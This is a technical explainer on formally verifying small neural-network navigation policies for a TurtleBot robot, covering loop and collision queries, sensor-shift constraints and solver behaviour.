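# Verifying that mapless robot navigation policies avoid collisions and endless loops

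## Robots that navigate without a map, and what a verifier can ask of them

In mapless navigation, a robot must reach a target without a map, using only its current sensor readings and the target's relative position. In most recent work, a neural network steers the robot. Engineers train the network by trial and error in simulation, and the trained robot often reaches the target in nearly every run. But test runs cover only the situations that arise in them. A network that has never hit a wall in testing may still drive into one when it receives a certain pattern of distance readings, or it may turn left and right on the spot forever even though the path to the target is open. Formal verification looks for such faults before they occur. A program called a verifier takes the trained network and a mathematical description of a fault, then either produces a situation in which the fault occurs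 or proves that none exists within the stated limits.

Conventional planners for wheeled robots use an obstacle map, which someone has to build with a precise laser scanner and keep up to date. Tai, Paolo and Liu (2017), in *Virtual-to-real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a network could navigate without such a map. The network took in ten distance readings, the robot's previous velocity and the target's distance and direction, and it output a forward speed and a turning rate. After almost 20 hours of training in simulation, it steered a real robot through an office from target to target without a collision, though not always smoothly in narrow passages. The method still needs a separate localisation system to provide the target's relative position.

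The task is only partly observable, meaning that the robot's current readings do not determine its situation. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation* (Yang, Frivik and colleagues, 2025) formalises this as a problem in which the robot must estimate the true state from its current and earlier observations. For example, a robot whose sensors reach one metre gets identical readings at the mouth of an open corridor and at the mouth of one that ends in a wall two metres ahead. A network that uses only current readings must therefore respond identically to both. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers a similar robot, gives partial observability as one reason why an action has no clear correspondence with its consequences.

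### The TurtleBot and its network

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022, published at the TACAS conference in 2023), Amir, Corsi and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to apply formal verification to several consecutive steps of a real navigation robot. They used the TurtleBot 3, an inexpensive research robot about 14 by 18 cm across and 19 cm high. It carries a lidar, a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest object along a laser beam. The lidar scans a full circle and reaches 3.5 m, but Amir and colleagues capped the range at 1 m and used only seven beams, spaced 30 degrees apart across the half-circle in front of the robot, with none behind it. At a distance of 1 m, neighbouring beams are about half a metre apart, so a table leg can stand between them undetected.

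The network has nine inputs, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1: the seven lidar readings, the angle to the target and the distance to the target. Two hidden layers of 16 neurons each follow. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output layer scores three actions: move forward 5 cm, turn left 30 degrees, and turn right 30 degrees. The robot performs the action with the highest score. A function that maps observations to actions in this way is called a policy.

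This network is deliberately small, with fewer than 500 weights and constants. Earlier work on the same robot had used 64 neurons per layer and five actions. Amir and colleagues found that 16 neurons per layer and three actions did about as well and made verification faster. They also matched the turning angle to the spacing of the beams so that a turn shifts most readings by exactly one position, which is easy to write as a constraint. Current policies are far larger. The one in *Beyond Specialization* (2026) takes 1,200 laser rays and outputs continuous speeds. Results for the TurtleBot therefore don't automatically carry over to such systems.

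### The reward and the training

Amir and colleagues trained the network by deep reinforcement learning. The simulated robot tries an action and receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so as to raise the total reward it can expect. At step t the reward was

rₜ = α · (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) − β

where dₜ is the distance to the target, α = 3 and β = 0.001. The bracket is positive when the robot has come closer. The constant β charges a small fee for every step and so favours short routes. Reaching the target brought an additional +1 and a collision −1. The ingredients are standard: Tai and colleagues had already combined a progress term with rewards for arrival and collision, and *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) still uses that form.

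The constants suggest why a trained robot might get stuck. Training discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. A robot that turns on the spot receives a penalty of 0.001 per step, so turning forever gives a total discounted penalty of 0.1, a tenth of the penalty for an immediate crash. The robot also forgoes the reward for arriving, which is a larger incentive not to loop, but the formula has no specific penalty for looping.

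The policies were trained with three algorithms. Double deep Q-network (DDQN), introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015), learns to estimate the future reward for each action, and the robot takes the action with the highest estimate. The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so DDQN uses one set of weights to pick the action and another to value it. Reinforce changes the policy directly, without such estimates, making an action more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), also changes the policy directly but limits the size of each update. Once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction (20 per cent for the TurtleBot), moving it further in the same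 direction no longer improves the training objective. With PPO, the TurtleBot study also used a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward.

Amir and colleagues kept only policies that had reached the target in at least 96 per cent of training runs. These success rates gave little reason to prefer one policy to another, so the researchers used verification to tell them apart.

### No chance and no memory

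The policy Amir and colleagues checked is deterministic, so the same nine numbers always produce the same action. DDQN policies already work this way. Reinforce and PPO policies produce probabilities, from which the robot draws an action at random during training, but the team treated these policies as deterministic for verification too. They acknowledge that if such a policy draws its actions at random in operation, a fault the verifier found may occur, and the method doesn't show how likely it is.

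The policy also has no memory, so its output depends only on the current nine numbers. If the robot makes a few turns on the spot among fixed obstacles and ends with exactly the readings it began with, it will repeat those turns endlessly.

This argument depends on both facts. A policy that chose its actions at random would eventually leave the loop, provided the probability of moving forward stayed above some positive minimum. A policy with memory could change its action after turning for a while. Many newer policies have some form of memory. Yang and colleagues use a recurrent network, which carries internal values from one step to the next, and the baseline network in *Beyond Specialization* receives three successive observations at once. For a recurrent policy, a repeated sensor reading does not prove a loop, because the internal values would have to repeat as well.

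### Verification queries

A verification query has three parts: a network N, a precondition P on its inputs and a postcondition Q on its outputs. The solver checks whether any input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). By convention, Q describes unwanted behaviour. For the TurtleBot, P might require a close obstacle straight ahead and free space to the sides, and Q might require that "forward" receive the highest score. SAT, short for satisfiable, means that such an input exists, and the solver returns it as a counterexample. UNSAT means that no input satisfying P produces the unwanted output. An UNSAT result covers infinitely many combinations of readings, while a test run covers only those it encounters, but the result holds only for inputs that satisfy P.

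Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, give a network small enough to check by hand. It has three inputs, two hidden neurons a and b, and one output y:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

b = ReLU(2x₂ + x₃)

y = b − a

Let P require every input to lie between 0 and 1, and let Q be y ≤ −2. The sum 2x₂ + x₃ cannot be negative, so the ReLU in b never has any effect and b = 2x₂ + x₃ throughout. The difference x₁ − x₂ can have either sign, which leaves two cases:

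- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then a = 0 and y = 2x₂ + x₃, which is at least 0.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then a = x₁ − x₂ and y = 3x₂ + x₃ − x₁, which is at least −1.

Neither case allows y to fall to −2, so the answer is UNSAT. But the answer depends on the exact threshold in the query. If we relax the postcondition to y ≤ −1, it becomes SAT, with the counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0. This is the only violating input in the cube of possible inputs, so random testing would almost certainly miss it.

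### How a complete solver searches

Amir and colleagues ran their queries on Marabou, an open-source solver that Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe in *Marabou 2.0*. It works much like the hand calculation. A ReLU is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, outputting zero, and it is linear in each case. Once every ReLU's case is fixed, the query is a set of linear inequalities, which standard linear programming can solve. Marabou first uses the limits on the inputs to bound each neuron's value, which is enough to settle some ReLUs, as it settled b above. It then splits an unsettled ReLU into its two cases, tightens the bounds within each, and searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. If one case leads to a contradiction, the solver backtracks and tries the other. The method is complete, meaning that with enough time and memory it always ends with either a counterexample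 or a contradiction in every branch.

Splitting is worthwhile because limits on single neurons ignore the connections between them. In the sum ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, each term can reach 1, so the separate limits allow a total of 2. The true maximum is 1 because the two terms are never positive together, and splitting on the sign of x gives this tighter limit. However, n unsettled ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 4.3 billion for the TurtleBot's 32 ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved the general problem NP-complete in *Reluplex*, the forerunner of Marabou, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In practice, fewer splits are usually needed. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs settled all the others.

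A SAT answer is easier to trust than an UNSAT one, since anyone can check it by running the network on the returned input. An UNSAT answer depends on every case in the search tree, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that its proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Most solvers also use rounded arithmetic, and Isac and colleagues note that even leading ones occasionally return a wrong answer. Their solver, which builds on Marabou, writes out its UNSAT proofs for an independent program to check, and more than 99 per cent of them passed.

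Verification tools have changed since 2022. Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries, some of them loop queries for the TurtleBot, and found it at least twice as fast on 428. Marabou came second in the field's annual competition in 2023. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools for this year, and Marabou is not among them. The winner was α,β-CROWN, a verifier that computes its bounds on graphics processors. The competition's new input format, VNN-LIB 2.0, may be more useful for robots, because the old format could not express a property that involves several applications of one network. A loop query is such a property, since it applies the policy once per turn. Marabou users could already build one by writing several copies of the network into the query.

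### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the robot hitting an obstacle, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, here the robot reaching its target. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys the formal languages for such requirements. The most common one adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, so the two requirements become "always not in collision" and "eventually at the target".

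A short drive that ends in a crash is enough to refute the safety property, but only an endless run can refute the liveness property, because a robot that has not arrived after a thousand steps might arrive on the next one. A solver that handles a fixed number of steps can establish an endless run only by showing that the robot returns to an earlier situation and must repeat itself.

The lack of a map does little to hinder a single-step safety query, because an obstacle close enough to hit on the next step appears in the lidar readings unless it lies between two beams. A robot without a map may meet any arrangement of obstacles, so Amir and colleagues let the readings take any values within the stated limits and checked the policy's response to all of them.

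Liveness, the requirement that the robot eventually reaches its target, is hard to verify without a map. Whether the robot arrives depends on walls beyond the range of its sensors, and each step forward brings readings from parts of the arena that earlier readings didn't cover. A verifier with a map could calculate these readings. Without one, it would have to allow any readings at every step, including those from an arena where a closed wall surrounds the target. Since no policy can reach the target in that arena, a query for runs that never reach it would return a violating run for every policy and couldn't be used to choose between them.

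Amir and colleagues settled for a weaker property, that the robot never keeps turning on the spot forever. A turning robot stays in place, so it already has most of its next sensor readings, and the query doesn't need a map. They also required that the robot not be blocked on all sides, so that any loop the solver finds is caused by the policy rather than the arena. A policy that violates this property will never reach the target from the position in the counterexample, but one that satisfies it may still fail to arrive, for instance by driving around the same obstacle forever.

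## Writing sensor readings and movement as constraints

In a query about several steps, the solver has to find nine inputs for each copy of the network. If no constraints link the copies, it can choose each set of inputs independently. For example, the lidar readings might show a wall 30 cm ahead in the first step and, after a 30-degree turn, open space in every direction in the second. No robot could record these readings one after the other, so the counterexample is invalid.

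An UNSAT answer to such a query would still be a valid proof, because if no violation exists when obstacles can appear and vanish freely, none exists when they stay fixed. But UNSAT answers would be rare, and a SAT answer would not establish a real violation until someone had checked that the snapshots were consistent with each other.

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, represent the link between successive inputs as a transition relation. A state is one input to the network. The relation holds between two states if the action the network chooses in the first can lead to the second. For a query over k steps, the solver searches for a sequence of k states in which each can follow the one before. The hard part is expressing the relation as linear equations and inequalities, which the solver can process directly.

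One example is Aurora, a network that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its input is a sliding window of its most recent decisions and their results. At each step, a new entry is added, the oldest is dropped and the rest shift by one place, so consecutive inputs share most of their values. On the TurtleBot, the window slides across directions instead of time.

### The shift after a turn

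Number the lidar readings l₁ to l₇ from left to right, so that l₁ comes from the beam pointing 90 degrees to the left, l₄ from the one pointing straight ahead and l₇ from the one pointing 90 degrees to the right. Because each turn equals the 30-degree spacing of the beams, a right turn swings every beam into the direction in which its right-hand neighbour pointed before. If nothing else has moved, each beam returns its neighbour's old reading. With a prime for the readings after the turn:

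l₁′ = l₂, l₂′ = l₃, l₃′ = l₄, l₄′ = l₅, l₅′ = l₆, l₆′ = l₇, l₇′ = l₈

Only l₈ is new. It comes from 120 degrees to the right of the old heading, a direction no beam covered before the turn. A left turn is the mirror image, with the new reading at the left end.

The two remaining inputs are the target's distance and its angle relative to the robot's heading. The distance stays fixed because the robot turns on the spot. The angle changes by 30 degrees, which changes the input by 1/12 because the angle is scaled so that a full circle equals 1. A value that passes one end of the scale wraps round to the other, which requires a separate case in the constraints.

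The following table shows one right turn. Readings are in metres, and 1.00 means the beam meets nothing within its 1 m range. The target starts 60 degrees to the left, and angles are measured anticlockwise from the robot's heading.

| Input | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Beam 90° left | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Beam 60° left | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Beam 30° left | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Beam straight ahead | 0.20 | 0.60 |
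| Beam 30° right | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Beam 60° right | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Beam 90° right | 0.90 | any value in range |
| Target angle | 2/12 | 3/12 |
| Target distance | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The obstacle 20 cm ahead is now 20 cm away on the beam 30 degrees to the left, and the solver cannot remove it.

These equations apply only if the robot turns right, so the query must also require the first copy of the network to give "turn right" the highest score. Amir and colleagues fix the sequence of turns in advance and add the corresponding equations between steps. Two unlinked copies of the network have 18 free inputs, but the window reduces this to ten, and each further turn adds one free input instead of nine. According to Amir and colleagues, such constraints usually make a query faster to solve because the solver has less to search.

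Equations between neighbouring steps do not preserve readings that leave the window. In the table, the 1.00 at the far left drops out when the robot turns right. If the robot then turns back, that direction comes into view again as a new reading, and the equations would allow it any value. The query must therefore also require that a robot back in its starting position receives its starting readings again. Queries also use this condition to close a loop.

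The appendix of the TurtleBot paper prints the formula for the shift with both sides at the same time step. Taken literally, this would make neighbouring readings within a single observation equal, so all seven would have to be the same. The formula is almost certainly a misprint, because the main text and a figure in the appendix both describe a link between step t and step t + 1. Amir and colleagues published the original query encodings in the code released with the paper.

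### Whether a counterexample could really occur

A solver may return any readings that satisfy the constraints, however odd they look. If the robot only turns, nearly all such readings are physically possible. A thin post on each beam at the required distance would produce them, with the beam left clear where the reading is 1.00. The beams start from one point and never cross again, so no post blocks another beam. When the robot turns, each post moves from one beam to the next exactly as the equations require. Conversely, any fixed arrangement of obstacles gives readings that satisfy the equations. The constraints are therefore close to exact for ideal turns among fixed obstacles.

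Very short readings are an exception because the lidar cannot measure distances below 12 cm, according to its maker's data sheet, ROBOTIS's *LDS-01*. A counterexample with a reading of 5 cm could not come from this sensor, and a lower limit on each reading rules such cases out.

Amir and colleagues also confirmed collisions and loops from their queries on a physical robot, which is stronger evidence than the geometry alone. Neither kind of evidence shows that the counterexamples are common. A room with seven obstacles at the required distances may be very unusual, and a SAT answer does not indicate how often a robot would encounter one.

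### Why a forward step is harder

Suppose the beam 30 degrees to the left reads 0.50 m and the robot then moves forward by 5 cm. The beam keeps its direction but now starts from a different point, so it runs parallel to its old line, 2.5 cm to one side. The next reading depends on what the beam had hit:

- If it was a wall straight across the robot's path, the reading falls to 0.44 m.
- If it was a wall running alongside the path, the reading stays at 0.50 m.
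- If it was a thin post, the beam now misses it, and the reading may jump to 1.00 m.

The first observation doesn't determine which of these is right. The neighbouring beams help little, because at this range they hit their own obstacles about 26 cm away.

Even if every obstacle were a long straight wall, the constraint would not be linear. Let φ be the angle between the beam and the robot's heading, and α the angle between the heading and the line that meets the wall squarely. A forward step of length s then shortens the reading by

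s · cos α / cos(φ − α)

The verifier has values for s and φ but not for α, which differs from wall to wall. The formula gives the 5.8 cm drop of the first case above when α = 0, and no change, as in the second case, when α = 90 degrees.

Only the beam straight ahead is easy to constrain. It moves along its own line, so its reading falls by exactly 5 cm, or to somewhere between 0.95 and 1.00 m if it was at the limit before. A query could use this equation and leave the other six readings free. Any proof it produced would be valid, but its counterexamples would be hard to interpret, because the solver could replace a wall with a new scatter of posts at every step. A post that slips between two beams may also reappear on a beam a few steps later, or the robot may run into it. To keep track of such posts, the query would need the positions of obstacles as well as their distances along the beams,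 and a verifier with a map can compute readings from those positions.

A one-tenth-scale racing car shows the same sensitivity as the TurtleBot. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), which studies the car, notes that a small change in the car's position can alter its lidar scan dramatically. A network estimates from 21 lidar readings how far the car has strayed from a reference path. Because this was difficult for the network alone, the researchers added a particle filter, which combines successive observations into a steadier estimate of position.

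*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the consequences of an action are even harder to determine when controls are continuous. A robot that can turn by any angle will rarely turn by exactly the spacing of its beams, so its readings usually won't just shift from one beam to the next.

### How closely a real turn fits the equations

The encoding assumes that the lidar sits at the centre of the robot and that the robot turns around it. Mehmood's simulation package, *Multiple Turtlebot3 robot support in Gazebo*, includes a model of the TurtleBot3 Burger, the version whose size matches the robot in the study. In that model, the lidar is 3.2 cm behind the midpoint between the wheels, which is the point the robot turns around. A 30-degree turn therefore moves the sensor by 2 × 3.2 × sin 15°, or about 1.7 cm. For a surface that faces the beam, this changes the reading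 by at most 1.7 cm. Near the edge of an obstacle, the change can be much larger because the shifted beam may miss the obstacle. The sensor returns to its original position when the robot returns to its original heading, so the offset affects readings within a loop but doesn't prevent the loop from closing.

Measurement noise is about as large. ROBOTIS gives an accuracy of ±15 mm and a precision of ±10 mm for distances below half a metre, and ±5 per cent and ±3.5 per cent above that. If precision here means the spread of repeated readings, two measurements of the same obstacle could differ by 2 cm at close range and by 7 cm at 1 m, whereas the equations allow no difference.

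A query can make room for such errors. Instead of lᵢ′ = lᵢ₊₁, it can require the two readings to differ by no more than some tolerance ε:

−ε ≤ lᵢ′ − lᵢ₊₁ ≤ ε

Both inequalities are linear, so the solver can still handle them, but it has more combinations to search. With noise, a loop also may not repeat forever, because each pass brings slightly different readings, and one of them may cause the policy to move forward.

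Another approach is to clean up the readings before the network receives them. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes this for a mapless policy on a Hello Robot Stretch 2, a wheeled robot much larger than the TurtleBot. Each of the policy's eleven readings is averaged over a few neighbouring raw beams, then over the last three to five scans, and capped at 3 m, the limit used in verification. The researchers could therefore move the policy's verified safety component from simulation to the real robot without verifying it again, provided the cleaned readings stayed within the verified range. But averaging can also hide an obstacle. If two of five beams hit a post at 0.5 m and the other three reach a wall at 3 m, the network receives a reading of 2 m. For a sliding window, the average would also have to use only scans taken after the turn, or it would mix two headings.

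Timing matters for the same reason. In *Discrete Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mapless Navigation*, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) trained an earlier policy for the TurtleBot3 and reported that the robot's lidar updates at most five times a second. Their robot could turn at up to 90 degrees per second, so it could rotate 18 degrees during a single scan. The equations fit only a robot that completes its turn, stops and waits for a new scan.

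The turn must also be accurate. An error of one degree moves the end of a 1 m beam by 1.7 cm, enough to miss a thin post. If each turn is off by one degree in the same direction, twelve turns leave the robot 12 degrees away from its original heading. Errors that cancel do less harm, and errors are less likely to build up when a left turn follows a right turn.

Finally, the equations require the surroundings to stay still. A person walking past would change a reading between steps. A counterexample is still valid, since a robot can get stuck in an ordinary room where nothing is moving. But an UNSAT answer proves the property only for fixed obstacles and exact turns, and the policy might act differently when something moves.

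### What seven beams can miss

Two neighbouring beams are 2d · sin 15° apart at distance d, which is 52 cm at the full range of 1 m, 26 cm at 50 cm and 10 cm at 20 cm. The robot is about 18 cm wide, so beyond 35 cm an object as wide as the robot can stand between two beams undetected.

A thin obstacle between two lidar beams can stay undetected even as the robot drives closer. For example, a thin post might stand 5 cm to the left of the lidar's line of travel. The front beam passes to the right of the post, and the next beam to the left reaches it only when the post is 10 cm from the sensor, which is below the lidar's minimum range. The robot can therefore drive into the post without ever receiving a reading from it. No query about how the policy responds to its inputs can detect this fault, because the post never affects those inputs.

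Turning on the spot doesn't reveal what lies in the gaps between the beams either, because each turn equals the beam spacing and the beams always land in the same twelve directions. With turns of 20 degrees, the same seven beams would cover 36 directions in a full rotation. Matching the turn angle to the beam spacing keeps the equations simple, but it also means that a turning robot learns less about its surroundings.

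### Designing the robot for the verifier

Amir and colleagues chose a turning angle equal to the beam spacing, a small network and three actions partly to make verification easier. The window would also work with more beams, as long as the turning angle is a whole multiple of the beam spacing. With thirteen beams 15 degrees apart, for example, a 30-degree turn would shift the readings by two positions and bring in two new ones. This would add more inputs and more unknowns per turn.

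The requirement that the robot turn on the spot is harder to drop, and many policies never make such turns. Marchesini and Farinelli used thirteen beams across the front half-circle, which gives exactly this 15-degree spacing, but their robot had a constant forward speed of 0.15 m per second and chose only among five turning rates. It made 20 decisions a second, moving forward 7.5 mm and turning by at most 4.5 degrees between decisions, so no reading shifted exactly to a neighbouring beam. The TurtleBot3 policy in *ROVER* (2025), which has 24 lidar readings, also steers at a constant forward speed. To use the sliding window on either robot, an engineer would have to change the robot's available movements and retrain its policy.

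Amir and colleagues argue in their appendix that matching the robot's turn angle to the spacing of its sensor beams makes verification easier and does not cause the loops. The geometry largely supports this. A right turn followed by an equal left turn restores the robot's heading whatever the angle, and a deterministic policy without memory will then repeat itself whether or not the beams line up. Likewise, twelve 30-degree turns complete a circle with any beam spacing.

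The match could still affect how often training produces a policy that loops, because a robot that keeps sampling the same directions gets less new information that could change its next action. Marchesini and Farinelli's earlier policy, which Amir and colleagues cite in their reply, is not evidence either way, because its robot always moves forward and so cannot loop on the spot. A fair test would be to train otherwise identical policies with matched and unmatched angles and count the loops in simulation.

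## Checking whether the policy drives into an obstacle it can see

A collision query concerns a single decision, so it needs only one copy of the network and no sliding window. The solver looks for an observation in which an obstacle is close in front of the robot, a turn would be safe, and the policy moves forward anyway. Turning doesn't change the robot's position, so Amir and colleagues treat moving forward as the only action that can cause a collision. They wrote three queries, which differ in the beam that meets the obstacle:

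| Input | Forward collision | Left collision | Right collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam 30° left | 0.2 to 1 | 0.135 to 0.185 | 0.2 to 1 |
| Beam straight ahead | 0.135 to 0.185 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 |
| Beam 30° right | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.135 to 0.185 |
| Other four beams | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 |
| Target angle | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Target distance | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 |

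The readings are in metres. The lower limit on the target distance excludes cases where the robot has almost arrived. All three queries share the postcondition that "forward" scores higher than both turns.

Each precondition covers about 1 per cent of all possible inputs, which is a lot for a verification query. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses the same forward, left and right example, but its precondition is a small region around one typical observation, just large enough to allow for sensor noise. The survey defines the postcondition as unsafe behaviour, but its formula mistakenly encodes the safe behaviour, a turn scoring higher than "forward". A solver given that formula would return SAT for any policy that turns away even once.

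### Where the 18.5 cm limit comes from

The lidar sits at the centre of the robot, so the robot's body keeps obstacles away from it. Amir and colleagues put the shortest possible reading at 13.5 cm. A forward step shortens the reading straight ahead by 5 cm, so an obstacle ahead must be at least 13.5 + 5 = 18.5 cm away for the robot to keep that clearance. If the obstacle is closer, the robot may hit it when it next turns. The other beams must read at least 20 cm, which leaves enough room for any of the three actions.

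The robot is 13.8 cm long and 17.8 cm wide, so its front edge is 6.9 cm from its centre and its corners are 11.3 cm from it. The clearance would therefore leave about 2 cm to spare when the robot turns about its centre.

In the main text, Amir and colleagues describe the property as no collision at the next step, but in the appendix they write that a violation leads to a collision in at most two steps. The robot's dimensions fit the appendix better. An obstacle 15 cm straight ahead is still 3 cm from the front edge after one forward step, and the robot hits it on the second. At 18.5 cm, the robot would need a third step to reach it. If a thin post is on the beam 30 degrees to the left, the robot hits it on the first or second step when the reading is below 17.8 cm and misses it when the reading is higher. Posts on the beams at 60 and 90 degrees need no query, because even at the minimum reading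 they are at least 11.7 cm to the side, and the robot extends only 8.9 cm.

The query constrains only the first action. After a wrong step forward, the policy might still turn away, and whether that prevents a collision depends on how close and how wide the obstacle is. A SAT answer therefore proves that the policy gives up its safety clearance unnecessarily, but not that it will crash.

*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives some idea of how often violations lead to crashes. The researchers tested five policies on a similar robot with 15 beams and continuous speeds. The policies collided in 1 to 2 per cent of ordinary runs, but in 17 to 23 per cent of runs that started near inputs where they violated a one-step safety property. When four of the policies started near the fifth policy's violating inputs, those four collided in only 1 to 3 per cent of runs, so the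 violations reflect real weaknesses specific to each policy, not just dangerous starting places. Still, most runs that started near a policy's own violating inputs ended without a collision.

### Why the other beams must be clear

If every beam could be blocked, the solver might return a situation where all three actions are bad, and moving forward would not clearly be a mistake. Keeping the other six beams clear ensures that the robot could have turned either way, so any violation is an error in the policy. The violation also shows which beam the policy failed to respond to.

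However, the queries leave out some of the most common obstacles. If a flat wall stands straight across the robot's path at distance w, the beams 30 degrees to either side meet it at w / cos 30°, or about 1.15w. When the wall is closer than 17.3 cm, these two beams read less than 20 cm, and none of the three preconditions holds. The forward query therefore covers a flat wall only between 17.3 and 18.5 cm.

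A robot can cross this narrow band in one step. Suppose it is 20 cm from the wall and moves forward, which is allowed because the front reading is above 18.5 cm. The robot is now 15 cm from the wall, its three front beams all read less than 20 cm, and no query covers its next decision. In principle, a policy could pass all three queries and still drive into a wall. Further queries in which two or three neighbouring beams are blocked at once would cover this case. They would be no harder to write, and the beams at 60 and 90 degrees could stay clear so that the robot still had somewhere to turn.

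### The slack margin

Amir and colleagues did not count every case in which "forward" had the highest score. They required it to win by a slack margin γ:

y₀ > y₁ + γ and y₀ > y₂ + γ

where y₀, y₁ and y₂ are the scores for moving forward, turning left and turning right. Margins of this kind are common practice because they exclude borderline cases, which a rounding error or a little sensor noise could reverse.

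To choose γ, the team ran policies trained with each algorithm for 100 episodes and recorded the gap between the highest and second-highest scores in about 4,000 decisions. They set γ at the 75th percentile of these gaps, which was 0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO. A wrong step forward therefore counts only if its lead is larger than the gap in three quarters of these decisions.

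This is far more than rounding requires. Ladner and colleagues report that, when checking counterexamples, the 2026 verification competition allowed a tolerance of only 0.0001 on a network's outputs and none on its inputs, because relaxing the input limits could create a solution to a query that has no solution.

The margin makes a SAT answer stronger. Every violation that clears the margin is also a violation without it, so the number of SAT answers is a lower bound on the number of policies that drive at an obstacle. The margin also weakens an UNSAT answer, which rules out only violations that clear it. A PPO policy whose "forward" score leads by 4.8 when a beam is blocked passes the query, yet the robot would still move forward.

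The three margins are also hard to compare. DDQN scores estimate future reward, so 0.042 is about 4 per cent of the penalty for a collision. Reinforce and PPO scores normally pass through a softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its score. If these policies use it, a violating Reinforce policy, with a lead of at least 1.904, would be at least 6.7 times as likely to move forward as to make either turn, so its probability of moving forward would be at least 77 per cent. For a violating PPO policy, with a lead of at least 4.821, the figures are 124 times and 98 per cent. Even a policy that draws its actions at random would therefore usually commit the fault in the exact situation that the solver returns, which partly answers the worry that it might seldom do so.

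Amir and colleagues set a separate margin for each algorithm because the algorithms' scores have different ranges, and a single margin would have been much stricter for some than for others. The percentile corrects for this on average, but not for differences between the 260 policies trained with the same algorithm. If every weight and constant in a policy's output layer were multiplied by ten, the highest score would still be the highest and the robot would behave the same. But every lead would be ten times as large, and an UNSAT answer could become SAT.

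A margin of zero would avoid the problem, because only the order of the scores would matter. It might also change the comparison between algorithms. PPO had the fewest violations, but it had 180 UNSAT answers that a lower margin could turn into SAT, while DDQN had only 15. Repeating the test would take little time, because only the 214 queries that came back UNSAT would need another run, and the one-step queries usually finished within seconds.

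### Collision queries for continuous speeds

Many robots choose a speed and a turning rate instead of one of three fixed moves, so there is no winning action to check. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote collision constraints for such a policy. It has the same seven beams and two target inputs as the TurtleBot policy, but 32 neurons in each hidden layer and two outputs, a forward speed v and a turning rate w. The first constraint, M1, describes a collision straight ahead:

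l₄ − 0.17 < 0.015 · v

Here l₄ is the reading straight ahead. The left side is the distance the robot can travel before an obstacle comes within 17 cm, and the right side is the distance it covers in one step. At v = 1 the robot moves 1.5 cm, so an obstacle closer than 18.5 cm counts as a violation, the same limit as in the discrete query, but a slower robot may get closer.

The other four constraints apply the same inequality to a side beam and add a condition on the turning rate:

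| Constraint | Beam that meets the obstacle | Turning rate that counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| M2 | 60° left | w < −0.2 |
| M3 | 30° left | w < −0.15 |
| M4 | 60° right | w > 0.2 |
| M5 | 30° right | w > 0.15 |

An obstacle on the left thus matters only if the robot is also turning left. If the robot drives straight ahead with an obstacle close by on the beam 30 degrees to its left, it violates none of the five constraints, although the discrete left-collision query covers this case.

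The constraints don't require the other beams to be clear, but M1 makes sense only if the range of inputs starts at 17 cm or above. If a reading could fall below 17 cm, the left side of M1 would be negative, and even a robot standing still (v = 0) would count as violating it.

M1 is still linear, so a solver such as Marabou can handle it. However, it combines an input and an output in one inequality, whereas the discrete postcondition compares only outputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verification competition's new input format can express linear arithmetic of this kind, which the old one could not. Continuous outputs also make a slack margin easier to interpret, because they correspond to physical movement. An engineer could require a margin in centimetres that means the same for every training algorithm.

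Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can satisfy all five constraints and still collide, for example with an obstacle between two beams. They promise safety only with respect to the listed constraints. To save time, they also checked this robot with a sampling method, which gives probabilistic guarantees, instead of the exact check with Marabou. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise does not aim to cover every possible collision.

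*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) replaces fixed distance limits with simulated motion. For each state, the researchers compute a reachable set, which is guaranteed to contain every action the network can output there. They then sample actions from this set and check whether the robot would collide before its next decision. This accounts for speed and turning together, which M1 to M5 do only roughly. But sampling can miss an unsafe action, and the researchers assess only states from their test episodes, so the result is not a proof for all inputs.

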